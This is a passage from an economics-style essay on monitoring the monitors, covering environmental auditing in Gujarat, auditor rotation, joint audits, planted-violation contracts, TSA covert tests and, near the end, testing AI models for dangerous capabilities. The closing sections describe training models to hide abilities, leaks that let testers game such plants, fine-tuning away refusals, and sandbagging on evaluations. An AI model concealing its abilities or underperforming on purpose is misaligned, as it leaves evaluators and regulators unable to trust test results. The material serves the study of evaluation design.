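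Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Without repeat readings, auditors could pocket the higher fee or hand some of it back to the plant, and if auditors were not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still bring them business. They cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

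There is some evidence on the effect of accuracy pay alone. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. Its timing was not randomized, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise. Accuracy pay also seems too small to explain by itself why auditors did the work. Doing the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than skipping them, while the least accurate auditors lost at most 17,500 compared with the most accurate. Auditors who did the work presumably also feared losing their certificate or their place in the scheme. That fear might explain why reports had already improved in the first year.

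The test also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken in the long run if the repeat inspectors began to collude with the auditors.

### Later evidence on who chooses and who pays

A newer experiment, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, varied separately whether a supplier chose its auditor and whether it paid the auditor. Auditors were more lenient when the supplier did both, especially when the information they saw pointed to bad practices. They were not more lenient when the supplier only paid. Being chosen did not make auditors think better of the supplier, so the leniency looks more like returning a favour than self-deception. This suggests that, in Gujarat's package, random assignment matters more than the central pool. But the experiment tested how auditors judge information, so it is weaker evidence on whether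 they would collect it.

Italy has used random assignment without the rest of Gujarat's package. Since 2012, its municipalities have had to accept auditors drawn at random from a pool of experts. Vannutelli's *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (2022) finds that the change improved budget surpluses and debt repayments, with larger effects where mayors had been most likely to capture their auditors. Barone, Conti and colleagues studied the same reform and found that reported finances got worse, as one would expect if auditors had stopped hiding problems.

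Honest auditing may make a town's accounts look worse at first, and may also give a mayor who expects it a reason to improve them. Published accounts reflect both effects, which are hard to separate without a second measurement like the repeat readings in Gujarat.

### From the trial to the rules

Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015. The new guidelines require auditors to be assigned to plants at random and their work to be checked a second time, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that auditors receive a predetermined fee. Software has assigned the auditors since March 2015, so neither they nor the regulators can choose who audits a plant.

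For some pollutants, the regulator now depends less on visits. Devices in the chimneys of plants in Surat send it live readings of particulate matter. In a later randomised trial, plants that joined a market for emission permits based on these readings cut their emissions by 20 to 30 percent. Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work?* reports that 99 percent of these plants complied with the law.

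India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) published the national Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. The rules require auditors to be assigned at random and leave fees to later guidelines. An auditor who suppresses, falsifies or otherwise distorts facts commits professional misconduct and can lose the right to audit, temporarily or permanently. That wording fits an auditor who hides a finding or makes up a reading better than one who measures carelessly but reports honestly. The government may therefore have to establish whether an auditor was dishonest or careless before it can punish anyone. A penalty for missing a violation would remove that need. In *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, two law students suggest changes that would bring the rules closer to such a penalty, including liability for negligent reports and a review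 of a random subset of audits.

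## Independence rules that weaken the search

Besides random assignment, ways to keep supervisors independent include moving inspectors to a new district every few years, bringing in outsiders, and sending two supervisors instead of one. All of these make side deals harder, but some also make searching harder or give each supervisor less reason to search.

Rotating inspectors lowers the deal efficiency, k, because side deals often depend on the parties meeting again. A factory's promise of future favours is worth little to an inspector who will leave the district in the spring. But she takes her knowledge of the factory with her, such as which drains run at night and who keeps the keys to the pump house, so her successor has to work harder to reach the same search effort, p.

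### The cost of a stranger

Suppose a rotation rule halves k to 0.4 and doubles the cost of searching, from 50p² to 100p². A bribe of 100 is now worth only 40 to the inspector, so a reward of 40 stops her from suppressing what she finds. But her marginal search cost is now 200p, so she searches only until 200p = 0.5 × 40, which gives p = 0.1.

| | Familiar inspector | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Deal efficiency k | 0.8 | 0.4 |
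| Reward that stops suppression | 80 | 40 |
| Search effort p at that reward | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Violations reported in 100 factories | 20 | 5 |
| Average payout per factory | 16 | 2 |
| Chance of a violation after a null report | 0.375 | 0.47 |

A state that cares only about corruption would call this a success, because its inspectors refuse bribes to hide what they find and each reported violation costs half as much. It might even take the drop from twenty reports to five as a sign that factories are cleaner.

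The fall in k does no harm by itself, because the state can always pay more than the minimum needed to prevent collusion. The harm comes from the higher search cost. The state has to pay the stranger 160 to search at 0.4, twice what the familiar inspector gets. This is safe because a low k also makes violations harder to stage. The stranger would have to pay a clean factory 250 to cover its loss, compared with 125 at the higher k.

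Whether the state should want strangers depends on V, which is how much a reported violation is worth to it. If V is 240, the best reward is 120 for either inspector, and the state gains 36 per factory from the familiar one and 18 from the stranger. If V is 80, it gains nothing from the familiar inspector and 2 per factory from the stranger. Strangers are therefore the better choice only when V is below about 94, where the state wants little searching.

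### Informed insiders and honest outsiders

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) studies a similar choice inside a company. Shareholders can check on a manager using an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude with the manager, or an external auditor, who must be paid but never colludes. Açıkgöz explains that the external auditor's short contract makes it easier to resist pressure from the organisation, but that an outsider may not know what the job requires. The best contract may have the shareholders send in the external auditor at random.

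Kofman and Lawarrée also find that auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager has enough to lose. But the shareholders should not threaten the manager with the heaviest punishment available, because a heavier punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. This is true even when punishments are unlimited.

A version of the factory example shows why the outsider's knowledge matters. Suppose the regular inspector gets no reward, can lose at most 200, and has found a pipe. The state sends an outsider who never takes bribes to follow up some of her null reports. If d is the overall chance that an outsider is sent and finds the hidden pipe, the factory will pay at most 100(1 − d) for her silence. That is worth 80(1 − d) to her, and she expects to lose 200d, so she refuses once d reaches about 0.29. An outsider who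 finds 80 percent of hidden pipes has to follow up 36 of every hundred null reports to reach that level, while one who finds only 30 percent has to follow up 95.

An outsider who stays long enough, such as a tester embedded at an AI company, may gain both an insider's knowledge and an insider's friendships.

### Setting two supervisors against each other

If no incorruptible outsider is available, the principal can hire two corruptible supervisors to check each other. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) shows how this can work. In the earlier example based on Tirole's model, a low-cost agent would lose 40 if the proof came out, and a single supervisor saved the principal nothing when bribes kept their full value.

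If two supervisors both hold the proof, the agent has to bribe both and can afford at most 20 each. The principal announces that if their reports differ, the one who produced the proof will get slightly more than 20 and the one who hid it will lose slightly more than 20. Each supervisor then does better by reporting, whatever the other does. Both report, so their reports agree and the principal never pays the reward. The scheme requires that the supervisors cannot talk to each other, and Kofman and Lawarrée note that collusion becomes more likely if the same people play the game repeatedly.

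A second supervisor is expensive, so they also ask whether the principal could send one only some of the time, after the first has reported. Under reasonable limits on rewards and punishments, this fails if the supervisors always know who went first or never know. It works if the principal sometimes tells the second supervisor her position and keeps the agent uncertain. A second supervisor who knows that the first took a bribe can collect the reward for exposing it, so she asks for a larger bribe than the agent, who has already paid once, is willing to pay.

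Kofman and Lawarrée exclude shirking from this model by assuming that supervisors learn the truth without effort. When searching takes effort, each supervisor can leave some of it to the other.

### When each relies on the other

The earlier inspector, who gets no reward but loses an average of 80 for each violation she misses, searches at 0.4 when she works alone. Now the state sends two such inspectors, who search separately. If either reports the pipe, the state doesn't punish the other for missing it. If both miss it and it later comes to light, each pays the full penalty.

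If the second inspector searches at p₂, the first one's search makes a difference only in the cases that the second misses, a share of 1 − p₂. She therefore chooses p₁ so that

100p₁ = 0.5 × 80 × (1 − p₂) = 40(1 − p₂)

The two inspectors are alike, so both search at the same p:

p = 0.4(1 − p), or p = 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.29

Each searches less than she would alone, which economists call free-riding. Both miss the pipe with probability 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.51, so the chance that at least one finds it rises from 0.4 to 0.49. The two searches together cost 8.2, hardly more than the 8 that one inspector spends working alone, because searching gets more expensive as it goes on and each inspector stops earlier.

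The gain depends on how hard a single inspector would have worked.

| Expected loss from a miss | One inspector's search | Search by each of two | Chance that at least one of the two finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 80 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 124 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 160 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

An inspector who would search at level m alone searches at m/(1 + m) when there are two. Together they find the pipe with probability 1 − 1/(1 + m)², which exceeds m only when m + m² is less than 1, or m is below about 0.62. Above that level, adding a second inspector lowers the chance of finding the pipe.

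The gain also disappears if the inspectors split the penalty. With an expected loss of 40 instead of 80, each inspector searches at 0.17, and together they find the pipe 31 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for one inspector who bears the whole loss. In this model, a pair that splits the penalty equally is always less likely to find the pipe than a single inspector who bears all of it.

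The calculation also assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that they look in the same places in the same order, so that whoever searches less finds nothing the other misses. Then one searches at 0.4 and the other does no work, so the state pays two inspectors but gets the results of one.

The second inspector still makes bribery harder. If both have found the pipe, each risks 80 by hiding it, and the factory would have to pay each of them 100 to make up for that. The total of 200 is twice what the factory stands to lose.

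The state can stop the free-riding by punishing an inspector for missing what the other one found. If one in ten of the violations that both miss surfaces anyway, a penalty of about 174 for any exposed miss is enough to make both search at 0.4. The single inspector needed a penalty of 800 to search that hard. Together the two find 64 percent of violations. They have to search and report separately so that the state can see who missed what.

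### Joint audits

In a joint audit, two accounting firms share responsibility for checking one company and sign a single report, so outsiders cannot see which of them missed something. France has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966. *Effects of and experiences with joint audit* (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021), a review for the Dutch finance ministry, reports that the French parliament wanted to reduce the risk of collusion between a single auditor and a company's managers. The French audit regulator still gave this reason in 2021, but had never tested whether joint audits reduce that risk.

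*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu, Simunic and Ye, 2014) presents the first theoretical model of joint audits, in which free-riding is central. It assumes that a small firm pays more than a big one to gather precise evidence and suffers less if the accounts turn out to be wrong. In the model, a big firm and a small firm auditing together gather less precise evidence than the big firm would have gathered alone, while two big firms produce evidence exactly as precise as one. The European Commission was considering a rule that would have encouraged mixed pairs, because it wanted smaller firms to gain market share.

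The model contains no field data, but some is available from Denmark, which abolished compulsory joint audits in 2005. By 2009, only 19 of 182 Danish companies still had more than one auditor. In their review, Dijkgraaf and colleagues describe a study of listed Danish companies from 2002 to 2010. It found that joint audits cost more, but it found no difference in abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that a company's normal business does not explain. Researchers treat these accruals as a sign of flattering accounts. Most other studies in the review also found no effect on quality. Of the two exceptions, one came from Sweden, where joint audits are voluntary and the companies that choose them may differ from the rest, and the other covered only 32 Egyptian companies.

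An average effect of zero does not show whether joint audits failed to reduce collusion, or reduced it while also reducing effort. In a more informative experiment that the review describes, Hoos and colleagues asked senior auditors and partners at a large Dutch firm to judge whether a company was likely to survive. Some expected a joint auditor to review their work, some expected an internal reviewer, and some expected no review. The joint-audit group was the least sceptical, and the internal-review group was the most. All three groups considered about the same number of facts and took about the same time. Collusion is an unlikely explanation because the auditors had no real client to please. The researchers suggest that auditors in the joint-audit group felt less responsible because they shared the consequences with another firm.

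How the firms divide the work may also matter. Haak and colleagues found lower quality when the firms split it more evenly, which they attribute to free-riding or coordination problems. The French regulator requires a balanced split, partly so that one firm cannot just sign off on the other's work. It presumes that a split of hours and fees is balanced if it is no more uneven than 60 to 40, and it always rejects 90 to 10. French firms also divide the audit procedures between them to avoid duplication, then review each other's work. Much of the audit therefore gets one search and one review instead of two separate searches, so the figure of 0.49 from the factory example does not apply.

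The newest evidence is more favourable. In *Mandated joint audits*, Biswas, Lont and colleagues (2026) compared companies across Europe and found that French companies paid higher fees and had lower audit risk. Their joint auditors also appeared more willing to warn that a company might not survive. Biswas and colleagues interpret the higher fees as payment for more work. But France differs from its neighbours in more than its audit law, and an earlier comparison with Italy and the United Kingdom found no difference in abnormal accruals. Even if the new result holds up, it suggests more searching and provides little evidence about collusion.

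### Changing the auditor

Rotation could improve audits by ending a cosy relationship between auditor and client, or by bringing in someone who notices things the last auditor had stopped seeing. It could also make audits worse, because the new auditor knows less. These effects should look different in the data. If knowledge is lost, audits should take more hours and have worse results at first, then improve. Fresh attention should produce an early gain that soon fades. Ending collusion should uncover mainly the problems the client most wanted to hide, and the gain should last until the new auditor also grows close to the client.

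Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that new firms worked 17 percent more hours than normal in their first year, for fees 16 percent lower. They later raised their fees by more than enough to make up for the discount. Despite the extra hours, the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years than later. This looks like the result of losing the old firm's knowledge of the company, which in the model's terms made search harder. Departing firms did not reduce their effort in their last year.

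Another Italian study found signs of an independence effect. An Italian audit firm could serve up to three terms of three years each. Zanella's *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* reports that Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found the highest quality in the third term, when the firm could not be reappointed and so had less reason to please the client. But the auditor also knows the client best in the third term. If only learning mattered, the second term should be clearly better than the first, and if only reappointment mattered, the two should be about the same. The first Italian study separates the first three years from the rest, and this one separates the last three, so both effects may be at work.

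Rotation can also discourage an auditor from learning about the client. Suppose a new inspector gets a reward of 80 and could spend 20 on learning her way around the factory, which would cut her search cost from 100p² back to 50p². Without that knowledge she searches at 0.2 and gains 4 per visit. With it she searches at 0.4 and gains 8. If she expects to make seven visits, learning brings her an extra 28, which is more than the 20 she spends. If she expects to make two, it brings her only 8, so she doesn't learn the factory and searches at 0.2 both times.

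Italy's rules have accidentally created something close to this experiment. An audit firm must leave a client after nine years, and since 2006 the partner in charge has also had to change, now after seven. A partner who serves the full seven years leaves a successor with only two. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality at clients whose partner had the shorter period ahead. They had predicted this because they expected such partners to invest less in getting to know the client. Partners were not assigned at random, so firms may also have given the short periods to weaker partners.

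When only the partner changes, the firm keeps both its files and its commercial relationship with the client. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, studied such changes in the United States between 2008 and 2014, using confidential data from the audit regulator. CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication, reports a sample of 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes. On average, audit quality did not fall as a partner stayed longer, and the study found little sign that a new partner brought a useful fresh look. Hours rose and fees fell after a change, and both then reversed. Firms also had some incoming partners shadow the outgoing one, which probably limits the loss of knowledge. If long relationships between partners and clients were producing many side deals, quality should have declined over time.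 But the result doesn't measure the effect of the firm's own wish to keep the client, which remains when the partner changes.

*A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies published between 2000 and 2022. Favourable and unfavourable results were about equally common until 2015, and favourable ones have been slightly more common since. Most studies measure audit quality, and few look at independence directly, although it is the main reason for the rules. Governments have been inconsistent too. The European Union has required both firms and partners to rotate since 2016, while South Korea introduced compulsory firm rotation in 2006 and dropped it in 2010.

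Some supporters of rotation also argue that an auditor who knows a successor will go over the same accounts has a reason to be careful in the final year. This is the same penalty for an exposed miss, except that the two supervisors work one after the other. The penalty works only if the successor would report the predecessor's mistakes and someone would act on the report. Florio notes that a partner from a new firm is freer to object to earlier judgments than a colleague of the person who made them.

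### New inspectors in restaurant kitchens

The clearest evidence that new inspectors pay closer attention comes from restaurant health inspections in Florida. Some inspectors are stricter than others, so a change of inspector could raise the number of reported violations even without closer attention. Jin and Lee (2018) adjusted for this in *A Tale of Repetition* and found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector had reported on a second visit. They conclude that inspectors probably pay more attention the first time they see a place.

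Lost knowledge would have lowered the number of violations found, so fresh attention outweighed any such loss. Collusion is harder to rule out, because an inspector and a restaurant owner might become friendly after one meeting. But the previous inspector had been there only once before, which is little time to build the trust a side deal needs. The total count also doesn't show whether the extra violations were the ones the owner most wanted to hide.

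Kitchens and company accounts probably give different results because inspecting them takes different knowledge. An inspector who has seen a hundred kitchens knows where to look in the next one, so she loses little by changing restaurants, but an auditor has to learn how each new company records its sales. A factory with hidden pipes falls somewhere in between, because a new inspector would notice the smell that the regular one has grown used to but might never learn that there is a second pump house.

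## Testing the supervisor with planted violations

A state that sends a second inspector to check the first has to worry about whether the second one searched. If the state instead plants a violation itself, it already knows what a careful inspector should report.

*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) turns this idea into a contract for a supervisor whose search takes effort and whose observations nobody else can see. The 2010 version begins with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays him for reporting mismatches, he will report them without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie or to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. He has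 to count to know which report will earn his wage.

### Robinson and Friday

Rahman works out the payments for a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working costs Friday 1, and monitoring costs Robinson 1. Robinson learns whether Friday worked only if he monitors. The principal usually tells Friday to work but occasionally tells him to shirk, and she keeps these instructions secret from Robinson.

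Suppose she tells Friday to work 90 percent of the time. She pays Robinson 1/0.9, or 1.11, for correctly reporting that Friday worked, and 1/0.1, or 10, for correctly reporting that he shirked. A wrong report earns nothing.

| What Robinson does | Average pay | Cost of effort | What he keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors and reports what he sees | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rests and reports "worked" | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
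| Rests and reports "shirked" | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0 | 1 |

The supervisor gains nothing by resting instead of monitoring. If he rests, he has to guess. A guess of "worked" is right nine times in ten but pays little, and a guess of "shirked" pays well but is usually wrong, so either guess earns him 1 on average. If he monitors, he can collect whichever payment is due, which averages 2, and the extra 1 covers his effort. If the principal raises both payments by a tenth, the supervisor nets 1.2 on average by monitoring and 1.1 by guessing, so he strictly prefers to monitor.

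Equal payments would not give Robinson a reason to monitor. If the principal paid 2 for any correct report, Robinson would keep 1 by monitoring and 1.8 by always writing "worked".

Friday earns money only when the principal told him to work and Robinson confirms that he did. If Robinson monitors half the time, a payment of 2 for each confirmation is worth 1 to Friday on average, which covers his effort. If the principal makes both the checks and the planted shirking rarer, she saves on monitoring and loses less work, but the payments have to grow. If Robinson monitors one day in a hundred and Friday shirks one day in a hundred, the principal has to offer each of them a payment of 100. Rahman acknowledges that real payments may have limits.

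Robinson's information is soft, so the earlier rewards for findings would have tempted him to accuse Friday falsely. Here he loses the payment for a correct report if he makes a false accusation.

### Drums of dye

Planted violations would also solve several of the state's problems with its factory inspector. Suppose only one factory in ten is in violation. The state earlier needed a reward of 600 to get a search effort of 0.6, far above the 125 at which the inspector can profit by staging a violation. Now suppose the state hides a drum of harmless dye at forty clean factories in every hundred, so that fifty have something to find. If the inspector can't tell the drums from real violations and earns 120 for finding either, her search effort is again 0.6, and the reward is too low for staging to be profitable. The average payout is 36 per factory, the same as with a reward of 600.

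The drums also protect against a bribe not to search. A factory that doesn't know whether it is in violation expects to lose only 6 from her search, so it would pay her at most 6, which is worth 4.8 to her. She refuses, since searching is worth 18 to her, mostly because of the drums. Without them, the same reward of 120 would make searching worth less to her than the bribe, and she would accept.

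Her income also depends less on how many factories break the law. Buechel and Muehlheusser's inspector held back because a thorough search would deter the factories whose violations earned her money, but thorough searches don't reduce the number of planted drums.

Finally, the state can measure her search. If she reports twenty-four of the forty drums, p is about 0.6. She also reports six real violations, so the state can estimate that about ten factories in a hundred are in violation, and that about four in a hundred of those with a null report are too. It can't tell whether she overlooked the other sixteen drums or took money to ignore them, but it knows she didn't report them and can penalise her either way.

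If the drums are easier to find than a buried pipe, the state will overestimate how well she finds real violations. If she learns to recognise the drums, the state will learn only how well she finds them.

### When the worker tells the monitor

Rahman concedes that the contract has "a notable weakness". Friday knows what the principal told him to do, so he can tell Robinson. Robinson then writes the matching report without monitoring and keeps 2 instead of 1. Friday stays idle on days when he should be working and still collects his pay. Since every report matches, Robinson appears to the principal to be monitoring perfectly.

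Rahman replies that Robinson need not believe Friday, and that the principal can give him a reason not to. In a variation on the contract, she also pays Friday when Robinson wrongly reports that Friday worked on a day she told him to shirk. Friday then gains by misleading Robinson, so Robinson can't rely on what Friday tells him.

But Rahman adds that nothing can stop Robinson from buying the information. If Robinson monitors half the time, a successful lie earns Friday 2, while a correct report of shirking earns Robinson 10, so Robinson can easily pay Friday more for the truth than Friday would get for lying. The variation therefore works if the two can only talk, but fails if Robinson can pay Friday.

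Rahman's 2009 version sets out when this kind of contract can withstand groups that share their secret instructions and act together. Roughly, the principal must be able to detect when any group departs from its instructions. Robinson and Friday fail this condition as a pair, because the only evidence about either of them comes from Robinson's report. The 2010 version suggests adding a second worker, Saturday. In one arrangement, whenever Robinson is wrong about one worker, he pays a penalty to the other.

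The drums of dye would fail for the same reason. An inspector who visits a hundred factories and searches honestly keeps 1,800 after the cost of her effort. If she instead buys a list of where the drums are, she collects 4,800 for them without searching, and about 120 more from a light search of the other sixty factories. The list is therefore worth about 3,100 to her. With it, she finds two real violations instead of six. Because she reported all forty drums, the state concludes that she misses nothing and believes that two factories in a hundred are in violation when ten are.

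### Keeping the plant secret from the agent

Friday can leak the secret because he has to carry out the planted shirking. Ann avoids this risk by taking the money from the till herself. The state can likewise hide a drum without telling the factory.

Planting violations works as a test when the factory doesn't know about the real ones, such as a cracked tank. But a manager who has buried waste knows which drums are his. When the inspector shows him a drum, he offers her money if it is his and looks puzzled if the state planted it, so she learns which drums are real. If the state pays her only for finding planted drums, she could report those and sell her silence about the others, while keeping a perfect score. A reward of 120 for reporting real violations would stop this, because a bribe is worth at most 80 to her.

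To catch an inspector who sells her findings, the state can instead enlist the agent. The manager of a planted factory would offer her a bribe, and she could not tell him from a manager who meant it. Police forces have used such "integrity tests". Rahman quotes Lawrence Sherman's 1978 account of investigators in Oakland and New York, who dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see whether they handed in the full amount. Other investigators left cash in illegally parked cars to test tow-truck drivers accused of theft, or set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer protection for money.

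Planting violations has drawbacks. Telling Friday to shirk loses one day's work in ten, although Rahman suggests the principal could ask Friday to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks. A planted drum has to look dangerous without being dangerous, and somebody must enter the factory unseen, remember where the drum is and remove it if the inspector misses it.

### Undercover tests at airports

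Airport screening is the best-known use of planted violations. Real bombs are so rare that a screener who waves every bag through is almost always right. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers in the United States, therefore sends undercover testers through checkpoints with fake weapons and explosives. Rahman also mentions images of bombs superimposed on the screeners' monitors. These images cost little and require no accomplice at the airport, but they test only the person watching the screen.

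Airport screeners did poorly in the published tests. Fortune (2015) reported that they missed the weapon or explosive in 67 of 70 trials. In one trial, a tester set off a metal detector, and the officers who patted him down still missed the fake explosive taped to his back. For these items, p was about 0.04, and years of uneventful flights could not have revealed that. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, cite a source who said that screeners failed more than half the time in a later round of tests. Asked whether the failure rate was 80 percent, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark."

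A failed test does not show that the screener was lazy, because the procedures or machines may have been inadequate. Nextgov's *TSA needs to improve undercover aviation security tests, GAO says* (2008) reports that when the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) tested the screening of checked bags, testers declared a test invalid if the equipment was at fault, and did not record why. Officials explained that the fake bomb might have been badly made, in which case no alarm should have sounded. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended recording the causes of failures.

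Covert tests also depend on the testers remaining unknown. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that some testers had repeatedly worked at the same airports, which made screeners more likely to recognise them. The TSA's inspection office has since stopped testers from returning to the same airport within a set period, but the agency still notifies the airport's federal security director and the local police before testing starts. A second TSA office has let airport staff run many of the tests, and GAO found that this office could not ensure the quality of the results.

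The consequences for screeners also differ from those in Robinson's contract. By law, a screener who fails a test must stop doing that task until they complete extra training. This gives screeners some reason to pay attention, but one who stops every bag would never fail a test with a planted weapon. To penalise that, the agency would also have to check how screeners treat bags it knows are harmless.

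Information about the tests can leak without anyone paying for it. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) describes a test of security at fourteen airports in 2006. The inspector general's team had visited three when people in airline and airport security began warning one another. The TSA's communications centre sent about 388 of the agency's users a warning that the testers altered the dates on boarding passes, and that one couple included a woman whose ID had a photo of someone of a different race.

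A senior official recalled the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had received it, including four at airports the team had not yet visited. Nobody told the inspector general, who could have changed the testers or the method. The TSA replied that the warning had started outside the agency and that its duty officer had not meant to tip anyone off. The inspector general rejected that explanation, noting that the message referred to government testing and that nobody had alerted law enforcement to a suspected threat.

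### Giving two people the same task

A principal can also test a supervisor without planting anything. The main result of *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* is a chain of workers who check one another, but the principal does even better by assigning tasks at random and telling each worker only their own task.

Suppose effort costs each of two workers 1, and an idle worker's guess is right half the time. Nine times in ten, the principal gives them different tasks and pays them nothing. One time in ten, she moves one of them to the other's usual task, so that both do the same task. A worker on their usual task can't tell whether the other has joined them, but earns slightly more than 40 if the other has and their reports match. The chance that the other has joined them is about one in nineteen, so effort adds about 1.05 to their average pay, slightly more than it costs. The worker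 she moved knows that this is a check, so the principal motivates them separately, by comparing their report with something she knows herself.

The workers can therefore spend most of their time on different tasks, and each earns about 2 on average. As in Rahman's contract, rarer checks require larger payments. If the principal checks one time in a hundred, the bonus rises to 400.

The paper lists practical obstacles, including principals who can't afford large bonuses and workers who dislike risk. People who share equipment, accounts or a laboratory can also find out who is doing what. Like Rahman's paper, it distinguishes between workers who can only talk and workers who can also pay each other. If they can only talk, the principal may be able to deter collusion by penalising evaluations that match the other worker's information too closely, but side payments are a more serious problem.

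The two possible answers are equally likely in the paper's model, but usually not in inspections. If nine factories in ten are clean, an idle inspector who always writes "nothing found" will match a diligent colleague nine times in ten. The state would have to pay far more for matching reports of a violation than for matching clean reports, just as the principal pays Robinson more for the rarer answer.

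### Planted capabilities in AI models

A regulator could use the same method to test the people who search AI models for dangerous capabilities. It would give them a model that had been trained to show an ability only under certain conditions, and present it as an ordinary model. Researchers have published similar exercises, in which one team trains a model to conceal something and another tries to find it. The searchers in these exercises know there may be something to find, so they probably try harder than they would on a routine job. A regulator who wants to measure routine effort would have to hide the test among real assignments.

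Planting a dangerous ability in a model would create the hazard that testers are meant to prevent. A harmless substitute, such as skill with an invented code, avoids this, but testers looking for help with weapons might reasonably ignore it. If the regulator tells them to look for such substitutes, they may look for little else. It may be better to train the model to conceal an ability it already has. Even then, a little extra training might undo the concealment, while uncovering a real hidden ability could take weeks of elicitation, or drawing out what a model can do.

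Whoever builds the plant needs the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the skill to retrain it. For most leading models, that person must be one of the developer's engineers or an outsider the developer lets in. A regulator could use a model whose weights are public, but testers would probably notice that it was not the developer's.

Rahman warns against letting Friday run the test himself, because Friday would set the trick questions for Robinson and cheat to avoid paying him. A developer instead gains by telling its testers where to look, even if they offer nothing in return, because finding every planted violation makes their null reports on its real models more convincing. It could also discredit a strict tester by planting something almost impossible to find.

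If an outside team with access to the weights ran the test, the developer would no longer control it but could still find out about it. The engineers who provide access could recognise an unusual training run, and the staff who serve the model to testers could notice an extra version. The regulator's employees would have the list of plants, and testers who work inside the company might hear about one in casual conversation. The model's answers could also reveal the test if they differed from those of the public version.

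The regulator would need many planted violations to estimate a tester's detection rate precisely. If a tester finds three out of five, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 15 to 95 percent. Each additional plant narrows that interval but also adds people who know the secret.

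## Why an AI tester's effort is hard to verify

A regulator that cannot plant abilities in the models it sends out for testing has to judge the tester from its work records. An AI tester leaves far more records than a factory inspector, since every attempt by the model can be logged. But the logs record only what the tester tried, and the chance of finding a dangerous ability, p, also depends on approaches the tester never thought of.

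### How a search works

Testers first choose tasks that stand in for the danger. A tester worried about cyberattacks might use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Cyber ranges are larger exercises on a simulated network, where the model has to chain many steps together.

The choice of tasks already limits what a tester can find. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. On their cyber ranges, every model they tried scored zero unless it received hints, so the scores without hints can't show which model was closest to succeeding.

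The tester then needs a version of the model that will attempt the task. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal is scored as a failure. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to comply, and also trained it on biology with a web browser, it scored higher than human experts, who got about 20 percent. A tester who can't get a version without safeguards has to trick the model into answering, and may end up measuring how well the safeguards work.

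The rest of the work is elicitation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities, and AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques. Testers can prompt the model to plan or to break a problem into parts, and they can give it a command line, a programming tool or internet access. They can also run it inside a scaffold, a program that guides it through a task step by step, or have several copies criticise one another's answers.

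Testers also decide how long the model may work and how many answers it may submit. They usually limit the work by tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Extra attempts can help a lot when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of their professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker practising on copied software could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

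Extra training is the most expensive step. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error.

Testers usually go through these steps more than once, reading the transcripts, guessing why the model failed, changing something and running it again. In the hacking challenges, gpt-oss misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands and abandoned promising approaches too soon. A better scaffold might have fixed some of this. AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", and most of the craft consists of guessing why the model failed and what would help.

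### What a low score can mean

A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, that the tester did a poor job of eliciting its abilities, or that the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the model can do when better elicited. Nobody can tell from one low score how large that gap is.

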